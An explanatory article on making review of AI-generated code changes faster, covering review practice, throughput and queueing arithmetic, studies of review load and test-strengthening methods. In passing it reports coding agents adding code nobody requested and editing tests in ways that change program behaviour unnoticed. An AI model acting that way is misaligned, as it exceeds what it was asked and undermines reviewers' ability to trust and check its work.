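# Tools for reviewing AI-generated code changes faster: tests, static analysis, AI reviewers, proofs, risk routing and reviewer interfaces

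## How a generated change is checked and merged

Code review means reading another programmer's edits before they are added to the shared code. In 1976 Michael Fagan set out a formal procedure for it, with reviewers reading code line by line in long meetings. Most companies now use a lighter version in which the author posts the edits in a web tool, and one or two colleagues read them when they have time, comment, and approve. A change is a set of edits proposed for the shared codebase. GitHub, where many teams keep their code, calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. Merging a change means adding it to the main codebase once it is approved.

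AI agents, which are language models that can search a codebase, edit files and run commands, now write many code changes. A generated change is one that a model wrote wholly or mostly. It goes through much the same steps as any other change, and engineers designed most of those steps before agents existed.

### From request to production

Suppose an online shop's checkout program gets shipping prices from a second program over the network, and the second program occasionally hangs. The checkout program holds memory and connections while it waits, and if enough orders pile up, it runs out of both. The usual remedy is a timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for an answer. A developer asks a coding agent to add a two-second timeout to the shipping request and have the checkout program charge a flat rate whenever the timeout expires.

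The agent finds the call, edits a dozen lines, adds a test and submits the change. GitHub's Copilot submits its changes as drafts that a human must approve before they can merge, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*.

Next, a server compiles the code and runs the test suite, including the agent's new test. That test might replace the shipping program with a stand-in that takes three seconds to answer, then confirm that checkout gives up after two. When Copilot submits a change on GitHub, a person must by default press a button before these runs start. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the automated workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, which a bad edit could expose. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step with the setting described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval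 for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Removing it gets test results to the agent sooner but gives up the protection for those secrets.

A human reviewer then opens the change to decide whether it may merge. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the routine at Google. The review tool shows the edits alongside findings from automatic code analysers. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author replies or edits the change, and they repeat this until the reviewer is satisfied. More than 80% of changes needed at most one such round, and the median change touched 24 lines.

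A good reviewer would ask how the two-second timeout was chosen. Choosing the value is typically the hardest part, according to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. If the timeout is too long, the program keeps tying up resources while it waits. If it is too short, healthy requests fail and the calling programs retry, and the extra traffic can turn a slight slowdown into an outage. Amazon's engineers pick an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the delay that 99.9% of requests stay under. One Amazon system had a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that worked nearly all the time but caused trouble right after a release, when new servers first had to open a secure connection, which took longer than the timeout allowed. A test against a stand-in would probably not have caught this.

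The hosting tool records approvals and enforces rules about whose approval counts. If a GitHub repository requires approvals, the developer who asked Copilot for the change cannot supply one, so a second person has to. Since September 2026, administrators can make an exception by letting Copilot's reviewing function give an approval that counts toward the requirement, either everywhere or only for certain files (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and a Copilot approval lapses if anyone pushes new edits afterwards.

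After approval, the change is merged. At busy companies, it first goes through a queue that tests it together with the other changes waiting to merge. Release to customers is a separate, slower process. Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, described the company's method in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) later sent to the US standards agency NIST. New code goes first to test environments that imitate the real one. It then goes to "one box", a single machine or small share of capacity that typically serves at most a tenth of a region's requests, and from there to groups of regions in growing waves. The pipeline waits at least an hour after each one-box stage and at least 12 hours after the first regional wave, to give slow problems time to appear. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

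Alarms on error rates, delays and machine load run throughout. If one goes off during a release, the system restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has started to investigate. This rollback repairs only the running machines. The faulty change stays in the codebase until someone reverts (undoes) it. A production incident is a failure that affects the running service, and an escaped defect is a defect that passes every check and is found only after the merge.

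Alarms can also only catch problems that show up in what someone thought to measure. If the shop's two-second limit is too short, customers still get a price and error rates stay flat, but the shop undercharges for heavy parcels. At Amazon, no engineer has to look at a change again after the merge unless something goes wrong, so reviewers also consider whether the change has enough tests and monitoring and whether the pipeline can roll it back safely.

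### What human review is for

More than a decade ago, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, chosen by 44%. But of the 570 comments from real reviews that the researchers classified, only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as an overlooked corner case, and only five comments concerned security. Another 29% proposed tidier or more readable code. These counts don't measure the comments' value, since one serious bug can matter more than a hundred remarks about naming, but Bacchelli and Bird still advised teams not to rely on review for quality assurance.

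Defect finding is also the purpose that machines can take over most fully. A program can check a change against any expectation that someone has written down precisely enough, as a test, a coding rule or a specification (a precise statement of what a program must do). An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and comments on it, accepts it or rejects it. It can look for mistakes that no written rule covers.

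In review, the team also decides whether it wants the change at all, because code can work perfectly and still solve the wrong problem, or solve it in a way the team will regret. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590; most of those who answered on this point said their reviewing had moved toward design and intent. A tool can compare the edit with the request and flag intent drift, the difference between what the developer asked for and what the agent changed. But this comparison can't settle whether the request itself was right, and whether the shop should charge a flat rate after two seconds is a commercial decision.

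Review also spreads knowledge of the code. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand. The employee said it also made more than one person familiar with each piece of code, and that finding bugs was a welcome extra. A language model can summarise a change or answer questions about it, which may well help people learn the code faster, but only if they read what it writes.

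The last purpose of review is responsibility, since an approval puts a second name beside the author's. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) argues that a person must answer for a change however much of it a model wrote. His practical reason is that if the author cannot explain the code, the engineer on call will struggle to debug it. Software can record who approved a change and block a merge that lacks approval, but it cannot be held responsible for a failure or called in to fix it. A company that removes the reviewer can move the responsibility to the developer who requested the change or to the team that runs the automatic checks, and it should decide which.

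*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues against having people routinely read generated code. It claims that people reading agents' work on a screen are badly placed to find its errors, that they end up approving whatever looks right and passes the tests, and that waiting for their review then delays everything else. It proposes having an independent agent review changes and calling in a person only when the agent is unsure or the change exceeds a set level of risk. Practice already varies widely. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code, and the Debian operating system project, whose guidelines require it. The argument against human review is strongest for finding defects, where human reviewers had only modest success even before agents. It is weaker for the other purposes of review, and someone still has to choose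 the level of risk and take responsibility for the changes that fall below it.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

How much defect finding a team can leave to a tool depends on how often the tool raises false alarms, which are warnings about things that are not defects, and how often it misses defects. The table uses invented numbers for a tool that examines 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective, and gives at most one warning per change.

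| | Defect | No defect | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Warning** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **No warning** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the tool's warnings that are correct, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of real defects that the tool reports, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The 70 false alarms waste people's time and eventually make them less willing to read the warnings. The 20 missed defects matter most if the team plans to merge the other 900 changes unread, because about one in 45 of those is defective.

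Neither number means much alone. A tool that warned about every change would have perfect recall and a precision of 5%. Precision also falls when the problem is rare. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident, and gives the example of flagging 10% of changes while catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The table has the same proportions. But if only 5 changes in 1,000 led to an incident, the 100 flagged changes would include 3 of them, and precision would be 3%. That may be enough for deciding which changes need careful review, but it would be far too low for a tool that interrupts the author with every warning.

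Recall is harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can check whether a warning is correct, but counting missed defects requires knowing about defects that nobody has found. Evaluators therefore plant bugs or wait to see what breaks, though neither method covers every real defect.

### Why generated changes strain review

An agent can produce a change in minutes, and one developer can run several agents at once, but reviewers read about as fast as before. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes what practitioners think happens as a result, based on a sample of blog posts and Reddit threads sorted with the help of a language model. In these accounts, overloaded reviewers either skim and miss more problems, or spend more of the day reviewing until they tire and start to skim. The paper presents these accounts as opinions that still need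 to be tested.

Larger changes take more work to review. An agent can write extra code with almost no effort, and developers told Newman and colleagues that models tend to add things nobody asked for. In the shop's case, the agent might add an unrequested loop that makes up to three attempts at a request that times out. If programs call one another in a chain five deep, ending at a database, and each layer makes three attempts, the load on a struggling database can rise 243-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), as the Amazon Builders' Library article works out. The reviewer now has to spot the loop, find out whether anyone wanted it, and know what the neighbouring programs do. However, Agarwal and colleagues found that studies conflict on whether generated changes tend to be larger.

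The third difficulty is that there may be no author who understands the change. A reviewer who asks "why two seconds?" expects a reason, but several of the developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described authors who could say only that the AI had done it, or who passed each comment to the agent and relayed its reply. The reviewer then has to work out the code's purpose before judging whether the code achieves it. Bacchelli and Bird had found that understanding a change and the reason for it was the main difficulty of reviewing even human-written code, and generated changes make it harder.

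Reviewers have also lost some shortcuts. They used to read a careful colleague's work lightly and a newcomer's closely, but this no longer works when they cannot tell how much of the change the colleague wrote or even read. Clumsy code is also less useful as a warning sign, because generated code tends to be neat whether or not it is correct. Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample say this neatness makes them less careful.

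### Two ways to raise throughput

Review throughput is the number of changes a team checks to a stated standard and merges each day. The standard is part of the definition, so approving changes without reading them does not raise it. Where reviewers' time is the limit, throughput is

N = H / (s × m)

where H is the reviewer minutes available each day, s the share of changes that a person must read, and m the average minutes spent on each of those. A team with 600 minutes a day that reads every change for 20 minutes can merge 30.

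It can reduce m, the human minutes spent on each change, through clearer explanations, smaller changes and tests that a reviewer can trust. Halving m to 10 minutes doubles throughput to 60, and a person still reviews every change.

It can also reduce s, the share of changes that a person must read, by letting some merge after machine checks alone. Halving s would give 60 only if the exempted changes took as long to read as the rest, and the changes that are safe to exempt are mostly the quick ones. If the easy half took 5 minutes each and the hard half 35, exempting the easy half saves only 5 minutes in every 40, and throughput rises from 30 to about 34. The gain is much larger where easy changes make up most of the queue, or where they wait days for someone to open them. Exempting changes also carries a different risk, because the machine checks have to catch whatever a reviewer would have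 caught, and the changes have to be sorted correctly.

Adams and colleagues make the same distinction at Meta between earlier work that sped up human reviewers, for instance by nudging them, and their own system, which identifies changes where automatic validation can replace the reviewer. Deferred review, in which a person reads the change after it has merged, fits neither category well because it removes the wait before merging but takes the reviewer just as long.

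The same tool can assist a human reviewer or replace one, depending on a setting. Copilot's comments on a change may save the reviewer a few minutes. If an administrator lets Copilot's approval count and the repository requires only one approval, the change can merge without a human reviewer.

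## Measuring where review time goes

A tool that speeds up reading helps only if reading is what delays changes. *LinearB launches Agentic Studio*, a press release in Business News This Week, reports that Kraken, a customer of the analytics company LinearB, traced its slow reviews to time zones and reviewer availability, not large changes. In four months, Kraken more than halved its 90th-percentile review time, the time within which nine in ten reviews finish. A better summariser would probably not have helped it much.

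GitLab's *Repensez la livraison logicielle avec les agents d'IA* recommends that a team start by following one small, real change from request to production and writing down every wait and handover. It gives the example of a delivery that takes 281 days, about 32 of them spent coding. Halving the coding time would save about 16 days, or 6%. GitLab sells software for the other stages, so it has a commercial interest in the example, but any team can repeat the calculation with its own dates.

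### What to record

Suppose the agent submits the checkout timeout change at 10:00 on Monday. A reviewer opens it at 15:00, reads for 15 minutes and asks why the limit is two seconds. The developer looks up how long the shipping program usually takes, has the agent raise the limit to three seconds, and submits the new version at 11:00 on Tuesday. The reviewer opens it at 14:00, reads for five minutes and approves it, and it merges at 15:00.

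The change took 29 hours to merge, and the reviewer spent 20 minutes of that time reading it. Halving the reading time would have brought the merge forward by 10 minutes, while an alert that got the reviewer to start at 11:00 on Monday could have saved four hours. But if the reviewer started late because they had other changes to review first, saving 10 minutes on each of those would also have shortened the wait. So a team needs to know both how long changes wait and how many minutes people spend on them.

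Hosting tools record how long a review stays open much better than how long the reviewer works on it. They log when someone comments or approves, but not when someone is reading. A review that runs from Monday afternoon to Tuesday afternoon shows up as about 23 hours, which a dashboard may label "review time". To measure the working time, a team can ask reviewers to note their minutes for a week or two.

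Six measures cover most of what a team needs, and each can improve while checking gets worse.

| Measure | What to record | How it can improve while checking gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time before review | Time from submission to a person's first comment or decision | The dashboard counts a bot's comment as the first review |
| Active review time | Minutes people spend reading and commenting | Reviewers skim |
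| Rounds of revision | Times the author edits the change after comments | Reviewers stop asking for edits |
| Time to merge | Time from submission to merge | Reviewers approve unread changes |
| Revert rate | Share of merged changes that someone later undoes | Engineers patch faults with new changes instead of reverting |
| Escaped defects | Defects found after the merge, by severity | Nobody looks for them, or they have not surfaced yet |

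The first four describe effort and delay, and the last two describe results. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both kinds, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*. It tracks human approvals per change, human comments and the time changes spend waiting for a person, and watches revert and incident rates as guardrails. If those rates rise, the team concludes that it has moved human work elsewhere rather than reduced it.

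Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that needed reverting fell by over 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Splitting the same work into smaller changes also lowers the rate, because the reverts are divided by a larger number of merges.

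Escaped defects come closest to what a team cares about, but they are discovered late. A fault merged in March may surface in June, so counting defects by month of discovery attributes old mistakes to recent months. A better comparison groups defects by the month the change merged and counts each month's defects over the same number of weeks after merging.

Measures can also move in opposite directions. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, says its developers more than doubled their output after adopting an AI reviewer, but each change took longer. It attributes the delay to the same reviewers having more changes to review. It also counted 39% fewer requests for edits, which could mean that the code had improved or that tired reviewers had asked for less. It counted 20% fewer bugs per developer, which favours the first explanation, although the company was assessing a practice that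 its own product measures.

### Reviewer capacity and the queue

With the human minutes in hand, a team can work out how many changes it can check. The earlier throughput formula gets simpler if the team measures s × m as a single average over all incoming changes, read or unread:

changes per day = reviewer minutes available / human minutes per incoming change

Six reviewers with 120 minutes each have 720 minutes a day. At 20 minutes per change they can check 36 changes.

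Assuming two hours of review a day is generous. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites earlier research that put review at 3.2 hours a week at Google and a self-reported 6.4 hours among open-source developers. At Google's figure, the same six people would check between 11 and 12 changes a day. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research finding that developers would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

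A team that receives fewer changes than it can check will still have a queue, because changes arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. The simplest formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to the end of review:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 36 changes a day and 30 arrive, the average delay is 1/6 of a day, or 80 minutes of an eight-hour working day. If 35 arrive, the average delay is a full working day. A 17% increase in arrivals makes the delay six times as long because spare capacity shrinks from six changes a day to one. Reviewers need that spare capacity to catch up after a busy morning, and they can't carry over unused time from a quiet one.

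The average number of changes in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time, so it rises from 5 to 35. The formula no longer applies at 36 or more arrivals a day, because the queue never stabilizes. At 40 arrivals a day, the team would fall four changes further behind every day. Meta may be facing a similar problem. Changes per developer there rose 51% in a year, and Houck notes that the share reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

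By the same arithmetic, small time savings are valuable to a team near its limit. If clearer explanations cut the average review from 20 minutes to 18, capacity rises from 36 reviews a day to 40. With 35 changes arriving a day, the average time from arrival to completed review then falls from one day to a fifth of a day.

The formula rests on several simplifications:

- Changes arrive at random, independently of one another. Agents often submit several at once, which lengthens the queue.
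- Review times follow a particular distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. More uniform reviews would shorten the queue.
- The six reviewers act like one very fast reviewer, and anyone can take any change. In practice a change to the payment code may have to wait for the one person who knows it.
- Each change needs one review, with no second round, and review hours are spread evenly over the day.
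- Arrival and review rates stay constant for long enough that the averages settle.

Reviewers may also read faster when the queue grows, which keeps the waiting time flat but makes the checking worse. The result is therefore useful for judging how close a team is to overload, but not for predicting next week's delay.

### What happened when firms adopted agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) look for this effect using data from Jellyfish, which collects its customers' GitHub activity, calendars, AI tool use and records from Jira, a task tracker. Their 14 November revision covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

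The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which lets the study use staggered difference-in-differences. This method compares the change at firms that had just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at firms that had not. For example, if the average wait for review rises from 10 hours to 16 at the adopters and from 10 to 11 at the others, the estimated effect of the tool is the six-hour rise minus the one-hour rise, or five hours.

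This works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons unrelated to the firm's growth. The estimate would be wrong if many firms bought agents just as they were starting a busy period.

Woodruff gives these effects of adopting coding agents from the November revision:

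| Outcome | Change after adoption |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Waiting time for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% |

The last row comes closest to measuring finished work, because firms generally resolve an issue once its code is running in production. Chen and Stratton call that result borderline. The August version of the paper, with data only to March 2026, found a 23% rise in changes and no statistically significant rise in resolved issues. It also found no sign that issues had become bigger, which would hide growth in output. News reports from before mid-November use the August figures.

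By these numbers, review became slower and, if comments indicate thoroughness, more thorough. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the growing number of changes by approving them with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. The paper also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and on review rose by 43.4%. Because the number of changes rose by 35.7%, review labour per change rose by only about 6%. If the estimates for review labour and active review time are comparable, most of the 58.5% rise in active review time comes from changes sitting idle between comments, and people spend only a little longer reading each change.

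More comments could also mean that the code had got worse. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers caught any extra faults. But the study has no data on production incidents, as Woodruff points out, and firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. One of the 21 engineers interviewed for the paper described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code.

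Woodruff attributes the gap between 35.7% more changes and 13.7% more finished issues to reviewers sending bad code back. That is probably part of the reason, but developers may also be splitting each issue into more changes or making improvements that have no Jira issue, neither of which would show how well review works.

Hiring more reviewers would be a slow remedy because reviewers usually know the code already. They did in 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms picked reviewers at random. Adopting AI reviewers has not removed the problem either. Although 79.1% of the firms had done so, people still did most of the reviewing. Newman and colleagues found something similar at their large software company. They tested four measures of how much developers used AI for review or saw AI-generated comments, and higher levels were not associated with less difficulty with volume.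 This doesn't show that the tools are useless, because teams with the worst queues may be the ones that turn to AI review first.

Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. Both figures depend on how quickly coding improves in the model, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone. The simulation also assumes that review really becomes faster. Woodruff worries that managers will aim for the larger number by loosening automatic approval or setting targets for time to merge, which would look like faster review on a dashboard.

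### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows individual developers instead of firms. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI tool use for more than 100,000 developers. In a matched event study, it lines up developers by the week each first used a tool and compares them with similar developers who did not.

Finding those similar developers is hard because by 2025 many people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The economists therefore matched each adopter with someone from the same calendar week a year earlier who had been about equally active over the previous 12 weeks. With this method, anything else that changed between the two years could affect the result. To check for this, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI and confirmed that the two groups had followed similar trends before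 adoption.

The gains shrink at each step towards finished software. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) made 180% more commits, which are small saved edits. They submitted about 150% more changes and worked on 50% more projects, but issued only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, and at very high values, either can replace the other. A value of 0.25 is close to fixed proportions, so extra AI output adds little without more human effort at the next stage.

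A small calculation gives a feel for it. Let A be the amount of AI-written code and H the human effort that goes into checking and finishing it, and give them equal weight, which is a choice made for this illustration. With an elasticity of 0.25 the standard formula for output is

output = (½ A⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code (A) and human effort (H) are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, which is about the most that extra code alone can add. Doubling both doubles the output. Software passes through several such stages, so some of the gain from extra code is lost at each one.

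The study does not time reviews, so it doesn't show how much of the drop between changes and releases comes from review and how much from testing, packaging or deciding what to ship. It covers mostly public projects and leaves out companies' internal software. Data from the testing service CircleCI show a similar gap inside teams. Automated runs rose 59% while the median team's throughput on its main branch fell 7%, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

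### Why review got faster in some open-source projects

Review in open-source projects, by contrast, seems to have become faster. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) groups projects by how they adopted AI reviewers and compares their reviews before language models, in the early years of language models, and since agents arrived. Projects that rapidly adopted agent reviewers now take 4.5 fewer days per 1,000 lines of code than before language models, and gradual adopters take 2.5 fewer. Projects that rushed to adopt the earlier, simpler AI reviewers show no significant change in speed and have more "review smells", or signs of poor reviewing practice.

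Time per 1,000 lines can fall because changes get longer. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on 100 lines, and later 20 minutes on 200, has halved the time per line and may have missed twice as much. But longer changes don't explain the conflict with the Harvard figures. At the Jellyfish firms, lines of code rose only slightly more than the number of changes, so the average change grew by roughly 6%. Time to approval rose 56.1%, so time per line must have risen too.

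Differences between the samples explain more of the difference in results. Chen and Stratton measure what happens when a firm starts writing code with agents, which gives reviewers more work. The open-source comparison groups projects by their use of AI reviewers, which can respond within minutes at any hour. We would expect the first study to find longer queues and the second to find shorter ones, even in identical organisations.

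Review rules also differ between projects. A company often requires approval from a colleague, who is paid to give it. The sole maintainer of an open-source project can ask an agent for a change and merge it without a second person. The review time is then very short, or there is no review to count. Averages over many small projects will include a lot of these cases, so they are poor evidence of how a bank or a hospital supplier checks its code.

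But the division between companies and open source has exceptions. *AI writes faster than humans review* (2026) reports that at a company with 802 developers, monthly changes per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the changes. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, automated reviews came to outnumber human ones, and merge and revert rates held steady. If reviewers' hours did not grow, they spent about half as long on each change as before. The revert rate might have held steady because AI reviewers made up for this, because much of the earlier human review had caught little, or because reverts are too rare and too crude a measure to show the drop in review quality.

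### Vendor benchmarks and surveys

LinearB's 2026 benchmarks cover 2.7 million changes by 83,000 developers at 253 organisations, a larger sample than in most academic studies. Agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that at the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' changes merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of changes written by people, and that at weaker organisations only 37% of agents' changes merged in that time.

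These are raw comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the two economic studies despite their size. Teams may give agents tasks that nobody needs soon, which would wait longer whoever wrote the changes. ETN gives another likely reason: an agent's change may have no clear owner to press for a review. Either would cause long waits even without a shortage of reviewers. The same caution applies to the finding that the heaviest AI users merged 96% more changes a week than a year earlier, since the developers with the most to do may also use AI most. LinearB also published several of the figures while launching a product meant to fix the problem they describe.

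The LeadDev survey is smaller and based on opinion. It covered 377 engineers and team leaders in the United States and Europe, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Inc. Russia reported that 38% of respondents said review had slowed since their company adopted AI, while 25% said it had become faster. This fits the Harvard finding, but respondents relied on memory, and slow reviews are easier to remember than quick ones.

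The survey is more useful for showing what people mean by review. In it, 82% of respondents said staff still manually check most or all generated code. Yet 58% said they understand only the general idea of the code, and 11% said they mainly check that it runs and passes the tests. A company could therefore record a human review for every change and still have little idea how closely anyone had read the code. Many companies would not learn this from their own figures, because 24% of respondents said their companies track no measures of review. While 30% said their companies track spending on AI models, only 22% said they track defects found after release.

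## Strengthening tests so that reviewers can rely on them

Good tests can reduce the time a reviewer spends on each change. A reviewer who trusts the tests can read them and the request, skim the code, and concentrate on whether the team wants the change, instead of having to work out line by line what the code does.

### What a passing test suite shows

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. If the whole suite passes, the program produced the expected results on those inputs. It may still fail on other inputs, and the expected results may be wrong. Only a proof can cover every input, and a proof needs a specification.

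In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to speed up public projects and had also edited the tests. Fourteen altered what the program did on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Nine brought no significant speed-up or made the program slower. The sample is small and covers only one kind of change.

Tests are weaker evidence still when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Network libraries often have two time limits, one for making a connection and one for waiting for the response. Suppose the agent working on the shop's checkout program sets only the first, believing it covers both. It then writes a test in which a stand-in for the shipping program is slow to accept a connection, and the test passes. In production, the shipping program accepts the connection at once and then hangs, so checkout hangs too. The test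 can't expose the mistake because it rests on the same misreading as the code. People who test their own code have this problem too, but with a generated change, the reviewer may be the first person to think about the time limits.

One quick check is to run the new tests on the old code, where they should fail. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this check to grade agents' tests in a coding benchmark. It rejects tests that would pass whatever the code did. But it would accept the checkout test, which the old code fails because it had no time limit of any kind. A test of a new function also fails on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist there, so someone has to look at why it failed.

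### Mutation testing

Many teams judge their tests by line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. But a test can run a line without checking the result. Mutation testing measures whether the tests notice when a line is wrong:

1. Run the tests on the unmodified code and confirm that they pass.
2. Make a copy of the code with one small fault in it, such as "less than" changed to "at most", or a deleted line. The faulty copy is called a mutant.
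3. Run the tests on the copy. If any test fails, the tests have caught the fault.
4. Repeat with other faults, each in a fresh copy.
5. Look at the faults that no test caught, and set aside those that don't alter the program's behaviour.
6. Divide the number of faults caught by the number that do alter behaviour.

Suppose a tool plants 40 faults in the checkout code and the tests catch 28. Four of the 12 faults they miss are harmless. One replaces "attempts = 0" with "attempts ≤ 0", which makes no difference because the number of attempts is never negative. The score is 28 / (40 − 4) = 28/36, or 78%. Counting the harmless faults would have given 70%.

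The remaining eight survivors are more useful than the score because each reveals a missing check. If one of them changes the flat rate from £5 to £50 and every test still passes, no test checks what the customer pays.

Mutation testing has a serious weakness: it treats the current code as correct. In the checkout example, a planted fault that removes the connection limit makes the agent's test fail, so the fault counts as caught even though the limit is the wrong one. A high score shows that the tests check what the code does now, which may not be what the developer asked for. A tool also can't plant a fault in code that the agent forgot to write.

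Language models can write new tests that target the surviving faults. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports scores of about 89% on two sets of small Java programs. These programs don't need databases or stand-ins for other services, which cause many of the difficulties in testing a company's code.

### Planted faults at Meta

Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, applied the idea to large working apps, including WhatsApp and Instagram. Their system starts from a description of a concern, in this case privacy, and an example of a past fault. A language model then adds a similar fault to the code. If the existing tests miss it, the system uses a second prompt to check whether the fault changes behaviour, and a third to generate a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty copy.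 The system keeps the test only if it compiles, passes repeatedly on the original, and catches a fault that no existing test catches.

The system produced 571 tests from 10,795 pieces of code. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a team that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded almost half of them. Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The Messenger team accepted 90 of 100 tests and the WhatsApp team 50 of 91, a difference that Foster and colleagues think may reflect team culture. The acceptance rate shows how often engineers found the tests worth keeping, but not how many real defects the tests later caught, and the faults in the study were artificial.

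The harmless faults were easier to detect than might be expected, given that no program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code behave identically. In about a quarter of a hand-checked sample, the model had only added a comment about a bug. Stripping added comments and discarding identical copies raised the recall of the check for harmless faults from 47% to 96%, and its precision from 79% to 95%.

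### Properties and comparisons with the old version

The next two methods try inputs that nobody chose by hand. In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that must always hold, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to find one that breaks it. For a shop's discount coupons, the rule might be that the total after the coupon is never below zero and never above the total before it. A hand-written test might try a £10 coupon on a £50 basket. The tool soon tries the same coupon on a £3 basket and finds a total of −£7. Choosing the rule takes thought because a weak one misses obvious errors, as this one would if the program charged every customer nothing.

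A team can compare old and new behaviour without writing a rule, because the previous version supplies the expected answers. Suppose an agent rewrites the shipping price calculation to make it faster. The team runs yesterday's 10,000 orders through both versions and finds 12 with different prices, all for parcels whose weight falls exactly on the boundary between two price bands. The reviewer can look at those 12 orders instead of working through the rewritten function. The replay must run in isolation so that it doesn't charge anyone twice.

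Benchmark designers use the same technique. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task to write a much faster version of part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The grader compares the new code's answers with the library's, including on edge cases such as empty networks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code and must reproduce the original's output exactly. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, models that fail to rebuild a program fully typically pass at least 90% of the tests, so a high pass rate doesn't mean the program is complete.

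The comparison works best for changes that should leave behaviour alone, such as tidying code, upgrading a library or speeding code up, as in the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied. It doesn't catch mistakes that the new version carries over from the old one. If the change is supposed to alter behaviour, someone has to separate the intended differences from the accidental ones.

### Tests meant to fail

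Meta's later work addresses that sorting problem. The tests described so far pass when an agent or developer writes them, and they guard against future mistakes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls these hardening tests and contrasts them with catching tests, which are meant to expose a fault in one change by passing on the old code and failing on the new. The engineer either fixes the change or discards the catching test, which never joins the permanent suite.

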